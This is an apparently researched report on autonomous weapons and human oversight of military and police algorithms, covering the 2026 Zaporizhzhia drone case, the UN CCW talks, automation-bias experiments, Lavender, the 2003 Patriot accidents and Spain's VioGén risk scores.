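An automated machine carries out a task by itself. For example, a missile flies to coordinates that an officer has typed in. Here, a weapon counts as autonomous only if its task includes choosing what to strike. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands without help is not an autonomous weapon if a pilot picks the target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that not all autonomous weapons use AI. A landmine uses none and explodes under whatever presses on it.

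| Weapon | What a person chooses | What is left to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Missile aimed at coordinates | The exact point | Staying on course |
| Drone with "last mile" guidance | One object, seen on video | Following that object until impact |
| Drone that hunts for targets | An area and a kind of object | Which object to strike, and when |
| Landmine | Where to bury it | Whom or what it strikes, and when |

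Software that recognises a tank well enough to follow it can often find one too, so an update might turn a last-mile drone into one that finds its own targets. The definition that diplomats agreed on in September 2026 depends on what a system can do, not what its makers built it for. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained this in a session that the United Nations has transcribed. He also distinguished a group of targets from a category of targets. Officers who send a weapon against a particular enemy formation choose the group themselves, but if they send it to attack "tanks", the weapon selects which ones, and the definition covers it.

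### From a target profile to a strike

Before launch, somebody gives the weapon a target profile, the pattern of sensor data it will treat as a target. This can be a weight on a pressure plate, a radar signal on a certain frequency, or a class such as "missile launcher" in a model trained on pictures. A hunting drone then takes a picture, and its software finds the objects in it and scores how well each one fits the profile. If the best score is above the threshold and the object is inside the permitted area, the drone attacks. Otherwise it flies on and takes another picture.

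The officer who launches the drone knows the profile but not which object will match it first, because that depends on what drives through the area in the next few hours. An object can also stop being a lawful target in the meantime. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for humanitarian law, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilian passengers.

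Suppose a loitering drone circles over 200 square kilometres for up to six hours, looking for missile launchers. The area contains three launchers and 200 civilian lorries, some with folded cranes that look like launch tubes. The software recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 1% of the lorries for launchers. On average it would match 2.7 launchers and two lorries, so about 43% of its matches would be civilian. If the army knew that all three launchers were in a corner with only 20 lorries, it could confine the drone there and cut that share to 7% with the same software.

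### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe human control by a person's place in the decision "loop". With a human *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only after a person approves the target. With a human *on the loop*, it attacks unless a person stops it. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene after launch.

These labels describe whether a person can approve or stop an attack, but not what that person knows or how much time they have. The invented border officer, who had 20 seconds and a score to go on, was on the loop but had almost no control. A crew that fires a homing missile at a lone warship in an empty sea may be out of the loop within a second, yet know almost exactly what will happen. A person in the loop can also have little control if they approve attacks with little thought.

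A weapon can change category during a flight if jamming cuts off the person supervising it. A person can also be in the loop for one decision and out of it for the next, as in the best-documented recent case.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* in Tom's Hardware. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

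Kramer (2026) reported the case for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and a forensic team said that operators had sent the drone to that petrol station and left its software to choose the exact target there, most likely propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their reasons, some of which are stronger than others.

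| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | No pilot was steering by radio | The drone could have been flying to fixed coordinates |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer | The drone could run image recognition | The computer might have been only for navigation |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drone found its way by landmarks | How it chose a target |
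| Code naming the kinds of object to attack, such as propane tanks | The software could choose a target | Whether it had chosen one before the drone hit the wall |

The code is the most important evidence. As the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes, missing antennas alone wouldn't prove that the software selected targets. But only Ukrainian officials and the experts working with them have described the code, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The newspaper's reporters saw the computers in two other drones, not in the one that killed three people. In July, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* pointed out that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip a recovered Molniya contained. Nvidia has since identified its product from the reporters' photographs, but that doesn't establish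 what program the computer ran.

It is therefore very likely that nobody was steering the drone, and likely that its software was meant to pick the tank. It is much less certain that the software had picked any target by the time of the crash. The immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been the drone's failure to fly over a building.

People chose the petrol station. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. Unless this station was a military objective, sending any weapon to attack it was unlawful, and would have been even if the drone had flown perfectly and hit the tank. Russia might argue that the drone wasn't autonomous because its operators had chosen a specific group of targets, the tanks at one station. That argument would be hard to reconcile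 with a definition based on capability if the same software could look for tanks anywhere.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), Bondar had already inferred from the V2U drone's behaviour in combat that it selected targets independently.

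Soldiers may have died this way earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that ten Ukrainian drones cut their radio links near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the claim. Such tests were not typical of the war at the time. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

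### Three tests of control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. In this report, it means control by a person who can understand, judge and stop a use of force in time, and who is accountable for it. Others have proposed more specific tests.

The ICRC's test relies mostly on limits that people set in advance. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and supervision by someone who can step in. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to allow attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, which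 don't become civilian again within hours as the bus does.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a commander would hold fire because a school bus had stopped beside the target, the bus's presence must also keep the weapon from firing. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for the result.

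The United States has a looser standard. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. American officials told the UN talks in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. The directive also requires realistic testing, trained operators and, for most such weapons, review by senior officials. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions.

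The invented loitering drone shows how much these tests differ. Suppose it has a video link and a stop button, but jamming cuts the link for half the flight and the drone keeps searching for targets. Its commander has read a two-page brochure that doesn't mention crane lorries. The engineers know about the cranes, but not that the search area includes a motorway.

In a stricter version, the army sends the same drone over ten square kilometres of empty desert for half an hour, after scouts have seen launchers there. The drone ends its flight harmlessly if it loses the link, and the commander has trained with it and knows its typical mistakes.

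| Test | Original mission | Stricter mission |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Fails on area, duration and supervision | Probably passes |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails both conditions | Passes on tracing, mostly passes on tracking |
| US directive | Arguable | Probably passes |

A launcher is a military objective by nature, so the original mission meets the ICRC's limit on targets. The mission fails on tracking because the software looks only for launchers and would attack one whether its crew were fighting or surrendering. The stricter mission makes surrenders and school buses less likely, and the link gives the commander a chance to react to them, but the software itself is no more responsive. The original mission fails on tracing because no one person knew about both the cranes and the motorway.

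Under the US directive, a lawyer could defend the original mission by saying that the commander exercised judgement in choosing the target type, the area and the six hours. A critic would reply that the commander had too little training to exercise that judgement. Small Wars Journal criticises the directive for leaving some ambiguity about what counts as appropriate human judgement, especially where jamming is heavy, and calls on the Pentagon to specify when people may be taken out of the loop.

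The ICRC's limits seem the most useful for a treaty, because investigators can check how long a weapon operated and over what area. But a commander could comply with every limit without understanding the weapon. The tracing condition requires that understanding, and an armed force could test for it by asking the commander, before launch, what the weapon is most likely to hit by mistake.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

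The American standard is loose, which helps explain a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic, whose model Claude runs inside the Maven Smart System, barred the Pentagon from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might prove critical for national defence. He objected that current AI models weren't reliable enough to power them, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

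The Pentagon replied that it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a supplier should not dictate how the armed forces use its product. It then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

The disagreement could matter even if neither side wanted such weapons yet. American policy doesn't prohibit a weapon from choosing its own targets, so permission for "any lawful purpose" could cover one. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time, published a clause that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That protection depends on the policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. But it is reasonable to worry about private companies setting the limits on a country's weapons, since a company can loosen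 its rules too, and a competitor may have none.

### Should a weapon ever choose?

Jamming is the main practical argument for autonomy, because a drone without a radio link has nothing to jam. *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces had to shoot down an autonomous Molniya because they couldn't jam it. Drone pilots have also become prime targets in Ukraine, and an autonomous drone doesn't need a pilot near the front. An army can often overcome jamming and still keep a person in charge. The pilot can select the target before the link fails and let software steer only the last mile, or can steer through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. Autonomy helps an army most when these methods fail because the target stays hidden until the drone is out of the pilot's reach.

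Speed matters most in defence. A ship's crew may have seconds to react to several incoming missiles, and navies have long had guns that can fire at them automatically. The need for speed is a good argument for machines that shoot at missiles close to a ship, but a poor one for a drone that spends six hours looking for lorries, because there is time to ask a person before it fires.

Some experts go further and would require AI in weapons. They argue, as Kramer reports, that an artillery shell can't detect what it is about to hit, while an autonomous weapon can at least decide before it strikes. In September, at preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate made a related claim that autonomous weapons could do less harm than others. That may be true of some weapons, but a shell that misses usually lands near its aim point,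 while a drone searching for targets can strike the wrong one anywhere in its search area. Which is safer depends on who is near the aim point and who is in the rest of the search area, and no armed force has published combat figures that would allow a comparison.

Opponents' first objection is that these weapons are unpredictable, because image-recognition software may fail when conditions change slightly and defenders will try to make it fail. People in Zaporizhzhia have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to disrupt image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware. This may save the tank, but nobody can be sure what the drone will attack instead. Supporters answer that an army can test the weapon and confine it to places without civilians, which works for the desert mission but not for a city.

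Another problem is deciding who is responsible for a machine's choice. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if nobody could have foreseen or controlled the choice, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to blame the machine. The usual reply is that a commander who releases a weapon without understanding it deserves blame for doing so. That covers reckless commanders but not cases where everyone took reasonable care, though ordinary weapons also kill people in accidents that are nobody's fault.

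A lack of evidence may be a bigger obstacle to holding people responsible. Small Wars Journal warns that a weapon without a data link may leave no operator's log or video for investigators to examine. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky that the Russians had not encrypted the computer.

The objection from dignity would apply even if the machine made no mistakes. Christof Heyns, then a UN expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine cannot appreciate the value of a life, so letting one decide whom to kill treats people as objects. One reply is that a shell or a landmine can't appreciate the value of a life either, and the result for the victim is the same. But a gunner has decided to fire at a particular person or place. The objection seems strong against weapons that target people, but weak against those that target missiles. Better software can't answer it, though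 it could resolve much of the worry about unpredictability.

### What the UN talks have settled

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to provide it, including limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. Human Rights Watch urged states to keep these measures in its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

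The experts adopted a final text on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the text defines the weapons, restricts those that cannot comply with the law and affirms that compliance requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and some others insisted on cuts, and the text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. These omissions matter because a commander can't easily control a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict or explain.

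In den Bosch deleted another paragraph over the choice between "shall" and "should". He told the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) session on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria's delegate said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things.

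States also read the agreed words differently. Türkiye stated for the record that the words don't require constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use. Russia wants each state to decide what form human control takes, which would let a government call almost any arrangement human control.

The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations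 in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority.

A binding protocol is still possible by 2028, but the states that opposed it in November would have to accept it. Existing humanitarian law applies in the meantime. The draft for the September talks already lacked the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people.

### Robots in police work

Most police robots that have used force so far were operated remotely. In July 2016, police in Dallas put explosives on a bomb-disposal robot, drove it up to a gunman who had killed five officers, and detonated the explosives. An officer decided whom to kill and when, so the dispute was about whether the killing was necessary and whether police should have such a tool. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

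New York's self-flying police drones are autonomous only in navigation and carry no weapons. There is no public record of a police force using a machine that selects a person and applies force without an officer's decision. The ICRC fears that if armies develop autonomous weapons for use against people, police will acquire them too.

Police would find it very hard to use such a machine lawfully. Under human rights law, they may use lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. An army can set a weapon to attack whatever matches the profile of a tank, because a tank is a lawful target in war whatever it is doing. Police can't treat anyone as a target in this way, because only what a person is doing at that moment might justify force. That justification can disappear within a second if the person drops a gun.

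## Why do people approve a machine's mistakes?

A person who decides whether to act on a system's recommendations is a safeguard only if they reject the bad ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, makes them less likely to do so.

People with this bias make two kinds of error, which psychologists call errors of commission and omission. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation. The analyst who put a chatbot's false claim about a Chinese ship into an intelligence report made this kind of error. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. Some American officers expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike, so they may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that a target was sound.

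### Why people defer to machines

Time pressure is the simplest cause. A reviewer with 20 seconds per target can't read the intelligence file, so they can only trust the software or refuse everything. A heavy workload has much the same effect over a whole shift, and war adds to the workload. A former senior military official explains in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* that after about two weeks of fighting, commanders have worked through their prepared targets and start demanding new ones.

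A long run of correct outputs also makes people less careful. Suppose an officer gets 20 recommendations a day from software that is right 99% of the time. Checking every one thoroughly will turn up a mistake about once every five days, and the rest of the checking will seem pointless. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of experiments in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

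Operators who can't see how a system reached its output have trouble recognising when that output is unreliable and may simply defer to it, according to Wilbanks and Chappell's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes a similar point about opacity and speed. On-screen explanations don't always help. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple, or take too much work to follow, can increase misplaced trust.

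Blame is another reason people approve a machine's mistakes. People tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than a failure to act that does the same harm. An officer who overrules a recommendation has made a personal decision and will have to defend it, while one who lets it stand seems to have done nothing and can point to the software if it was wrong.

### Rejecting good advice

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

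Telling a crew to distrust its computer would make that kind of accident more likely. Reviewers need to tell good advice from bad, which is harder than being generally trusting or suspicious.

### Friend or enemy aircraft?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting. Its participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then got advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In some rounds, they got no advice.

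Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background switched 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people trust it more than they would with none. These figures measure reliance on advice, and they include changes that corrected a mistake as well as changes that introduced one.

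Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. This time they counted errors, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to find the right answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
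|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figure in the last row is probably too high. It suggests that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The researchers describe the 516 rounds in the table as those in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and AI gave the advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, which comes to about 524 rounds. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those. The 516 rounds therefore seem to include some in which participants already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

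The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often looks more reliable. It isn't clear that training caused this, because cadets differ from other young people in many ways. They also did better in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52%), although the estimates in the third row allow for that. Encouragingly, cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while that description made almost no difference to the comparison group.

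Real reviewers may defer more than either group did. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst who opens a list of recommended targets sees the software's answer first. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, and nobody in it was tired or under fire.

### Advice from chatbots

Newer experiments use language models, which can generate arguments for a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and let them consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Participants consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. Compared with working without a chatbot, accuracy in the first of three experiments was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made people more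 confident, even when it had misled them. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule for number sequences with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot tended to offer examples that fitted the person's current guess, which made people more confident but no closer to the rule. People who instead saw random examples that fitted the rule discovered it about five times as often.

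Neither experiment involved soldiers, and puzzles differ from intelligence reports. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how such tools affect its users' judgement, so outsiders cannot tell whether soldiers do better than the experiments' participants.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, which the software had classified as an anti-radar missile, and killed both crew members. On 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile, and killed the pilot.

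Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated system and got worse because units relied on automatic settings by default. Britain's Ministry of Defence published its findings on the Tornado in 2004. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The US Army had trained such crews to react quickly and trust the system, but had not concentrated on teaching them to recognise false alarms. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture headquarters could have given them. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

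Friendly flights also far outnumbered missile attacks, so even a low error rate was dangerous. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while Iraq had launched nine ballistic missile attacks. One mistake in 20,000 friendly flights would have been enough to cause two accidents.

The crew did what their army had taught them, and a missile could have killed them if they had hesitated, so a quirk of psychology alone does not explain their decision.

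### Two accounts of Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation into Lavender, a system that reportedly marked 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes its claim that, early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why the software had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was a man. They did this knowing that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

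The 10% error rate comes from the army's own testing, according to the sources in Ynet's report. An intelligence unit checked a random sample and concluded that Lavender was 90% accurate, and the army then approved it for extensive use. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, it marked 3,700 of them wrongly. The true figure depends on whom the checkers counted as a member of an armed group, since the system sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to one. A mistake could also kill people other than the one marked. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* describes the investigation's claim that another system alerted the army when marked men returned home, often to their families.

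Israel's armed forces, the IDF, denied the central claim. They said they use no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. Their directives require analysts to independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions.

These accounts contradict each other about what Lavender is. They conflict less about review, because the IDF described what its rules require, while the sources described what they say officers did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the two accounts partly compatible. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with The Guardian, so the newspaper's coverage doesn't independently confirm the claims. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later Washington Post reporting, think the claim that reviewers had only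 seconds was probably wrong. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. The IDF gave no figure for how long reviews took, so some may well have been very short, but nobody has shown that 20 seconds was typical.

If the sources are right, automation bias is only part of the explanation. An officer who skips a check that the army doesn't require is following policy. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that when an organisation's procedures require people to trust software more than it deserves, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them. Training individual reviewers to be more sceptical would do little good in such a unit.

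### How long does a real review take?

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 10% are wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors but approve the other 50 wrong targets. One person could review the whole list in under six hours at 20 seconds per target, but would need 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work, at 30 minutes per target.

Spending 30 minutes reviewing each of the 2,000 targets that American forces struck in Iran in the first 96 hours would have taken 1,000 hours. About 32 people, a tiny share of Maven's users, could have done this in the same 96 hours by each working eight hours a day. For buildings and other fixed targets, then, a lack of time to review is largely the result of staffing decisions, but a missile launcher may drive away before a half-hour review is over.

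Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to check something that could reveal the error. If 95 of 100 wrong targets are men, checking that each target is male can catch at most five of the errors, however long the check takes.

The number of refusals doesn't show whether a review works either.

| What the reviewers do | Targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Right targets refused |
|---|---|---|---|
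| Approve everything | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Refuse 50 at random | 950 | 95 | 45 |
| Find half of the errors | 950 | 50 | 0 |

Reviewers in the last two rows have the same 95% approval rate, but one group stops ten times as many mistakes as the other.

Better software can lead people to approve more mistakes if it makes them careless. For example, if reviewers catch half of 100 wrong proposals, 50 pass. If an update cuts the number of wrong proposals to 60, but reviewers come to trust the software and catch only 10% of them, 54 pass. If the update had instead cut the number to ten, the gain in accuracy would have outweighed the loss of attention, and only nine would pass.

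### Spain's risk scores for domestic violence

Spanish police have used software called VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner will be attacked again. Officers enter her answers to questions, for example about the man's controlling behaviour, and the software rates her risk. The rating helps determine what protection she gets.

In 2022 the algorithm rated Lobna Hemid, in Madrid, as low risk. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband got out of custody the next day and stabbed her to death seven weeks later.

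Officers are allowed to overrule the software and are trained to do so when the evidence calls for it. They still accepted its rating 95% of the time, according to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law. This may be automation bias, but the figure isn't enough to show it, because the other 5% may have been the cases the software got wrong.

Officers also have reason to trust a low rating, because it is usually right. According to Interior Ministry figures in a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, about 14% of women rated low risk and 8% of those rated negligible risk later reported further harm. An officer who accepts a "low" rating will therefore hear of no further violence in about six cases out of seven. But since 2007, partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. A judicial review covered 98 such killings, and the software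 had rated 55 of those women as negligible or low risk.

Women rated as facing little risk were 56% of those killed, but they make up 83% of the system's active cases. Women with higher ratings made up about 17% of cases and 44% of those killed, so each was roughly four times as likely to be killed as a woman with a lower rating. The comparison is rough, because the killings happened over many years and the 83% describes cases in 2024. Extra protection probably also saved some of the women with higher ratings. Still, the ratings are informative, and officers who ignored them would probably do worse.

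In AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, the criminologist Juanjo Medina, who has compared such tools, calls VioGén one of the best available. The Star credits it with reducing repeat attacks overall. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* found that some officers relied on it blindly, though hardly anyone thought women would be safer without it.

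Spain began using a second version of VioGén in 2025. It reportedly dropped the "negligible" category, so every woman who reports violence now gets at least a "low" rating. This should guarantee her some follow-up, but it gives officers no new reason to question a "low" that should be "high". Concern about the ratings has continued. *Spain uses an algorithm to rank how safe women are* (Diss and Wilson, 2025) describes the case of Lina Guillen, who went to the police in January 2025 because she feared for her life. Police assessed her with VioGén, and her former partner allegedly killed her later that year.

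### What makes approval a real check

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that several witnesses doubted that human approval guarantees control. Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that an approval button is not enough unless the person pressing it has the time and information to judge. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA raised the problem of having less time to make decisions. Joe Chapa, a research fellow in applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston, stressed audits and training.

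Information helps most when it comes from a source other than the machine. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to report an apparent American missile launch that a computer had detected. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes him as the kind of person people imagine when they call for a human in the loop. Petrov later explained that the computer had shown only a handful of missiles, and a real first strike would have involved far more. A recent photograph of the building or a report from another source might give an analyst a similar reason to doubt a target.

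Training should cover the typical mistakes of the system reviewers will use, and they should practise on cases it gets wrong. A short general introduction to AI might backfire, if Horowitz and Kahn are right that people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it most.

Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, without having to prove that the software is wrong and without suffering for it. An Israeli intelligence officer told Abraham that superiors were always pressing for more targets, according to Ynet. An officer in that position has a formal right to refuse, but each refusal leaves the unit further behind its quota.

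American policy guarantees little of this. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons doesn't cover decision-support systems, as IAPS points out, so it doesn't apply to software that can recommend thousands of targets. *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks Congress to require that a person approve each target, with enough time and information for genuine judgement.

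Even that rule would be hard to enforce without a record of each refusal, the reason for it and what later evidence showed. A sample of approvals needs the same follow-up, because approvals include the mistakes that reviewers missed. Sometimes the records alone would be enough to reveal a failure. If software is known to be wrong 10% of the time and a unit has refused none of its last 1,000 recommendations, the unit has approved about 100 mistakes.

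## Which safeguards work, and would people alone do better?

Each type of risk needs its own safeguards, and most safeguards have side effects. For example, a log of refusals helps with weak human control but doesn't correct an old address in a register. The table also includes fabrication, the extra type of risk that applies to software that writes.

| Type | Main safeguards | Evidence that they work | Likely side effect |
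|---|---|---|---|
| Poor data | Expiry dates, a record of where each entry came from, re-checking before use | Indirect, from medicine | Delays, and more alerts to ignore |
| Biased outputs | Separate error rates for each group, a suitable threshold | Good for face searches, none public for targeting | More missed suspects |
| Brittleness | Tests in unfamiliar conditions, limits on use, monitoring | Tests do expose failures, but no combat figures are public | Retraining produces a system that nobody has tested |
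| Lack of human control | Time, information, authority to refuse, logs | Some laboratory experiments | Approval becomes a formality |
| Fabrication | Tracing each claim to a document | Single cases, such as the Chinese ship | Slower reports |

### Warnings and blocks

An expiry date marks when somebody must check an entry again. A record of the entry's origin, often called provenance, shows who made it, when, and from what source. If a source turns out to be unreliable, staff can find everything else that came from it.

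Re-checking fixed sites takes few analysts. If an armed force lists 20,000 sites and wants to look at each one every two years, it has to check about 27 a day. At half an hour each, two analysts could do it, and 200,000 sites would need about 17.

Deciding what the software should do when an entry has expired is harder. Before the Minab strike, senior officers reportedly bypassed the target platform's warnings about old intelligence. The software could instead block the target. No armed force has published a comparison of the two designs, but Strom, Schinnar and colleagues ran one in medicine in 2010. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to usual practice or to software that almost completely blocked a dangerous combination of two drugs. Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of the blocks, compared with 14% under usual practice. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four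 patients had waited too long for a drug they needed.

Blocks work better than warnings, but the delay they cause can also do harm. A block that only a named senior officer can lift seems justified for buildings, because they don't move and an hour's delay usually matters little. It may not be justified for a missile launcher that is about to fire.

### Testing by group

The British face-search tests are the best evidence that thresholds can reduce bias. The strictest setting removed the old algorithm's false positives but made it miss more people, and it missed Black volunteers most often. Raising a threshold therefore replaces one unequal error with another, though the new one was smaller in this case. The newer algorithm reduced both kinds of error, which no adjustment of the old one could do.

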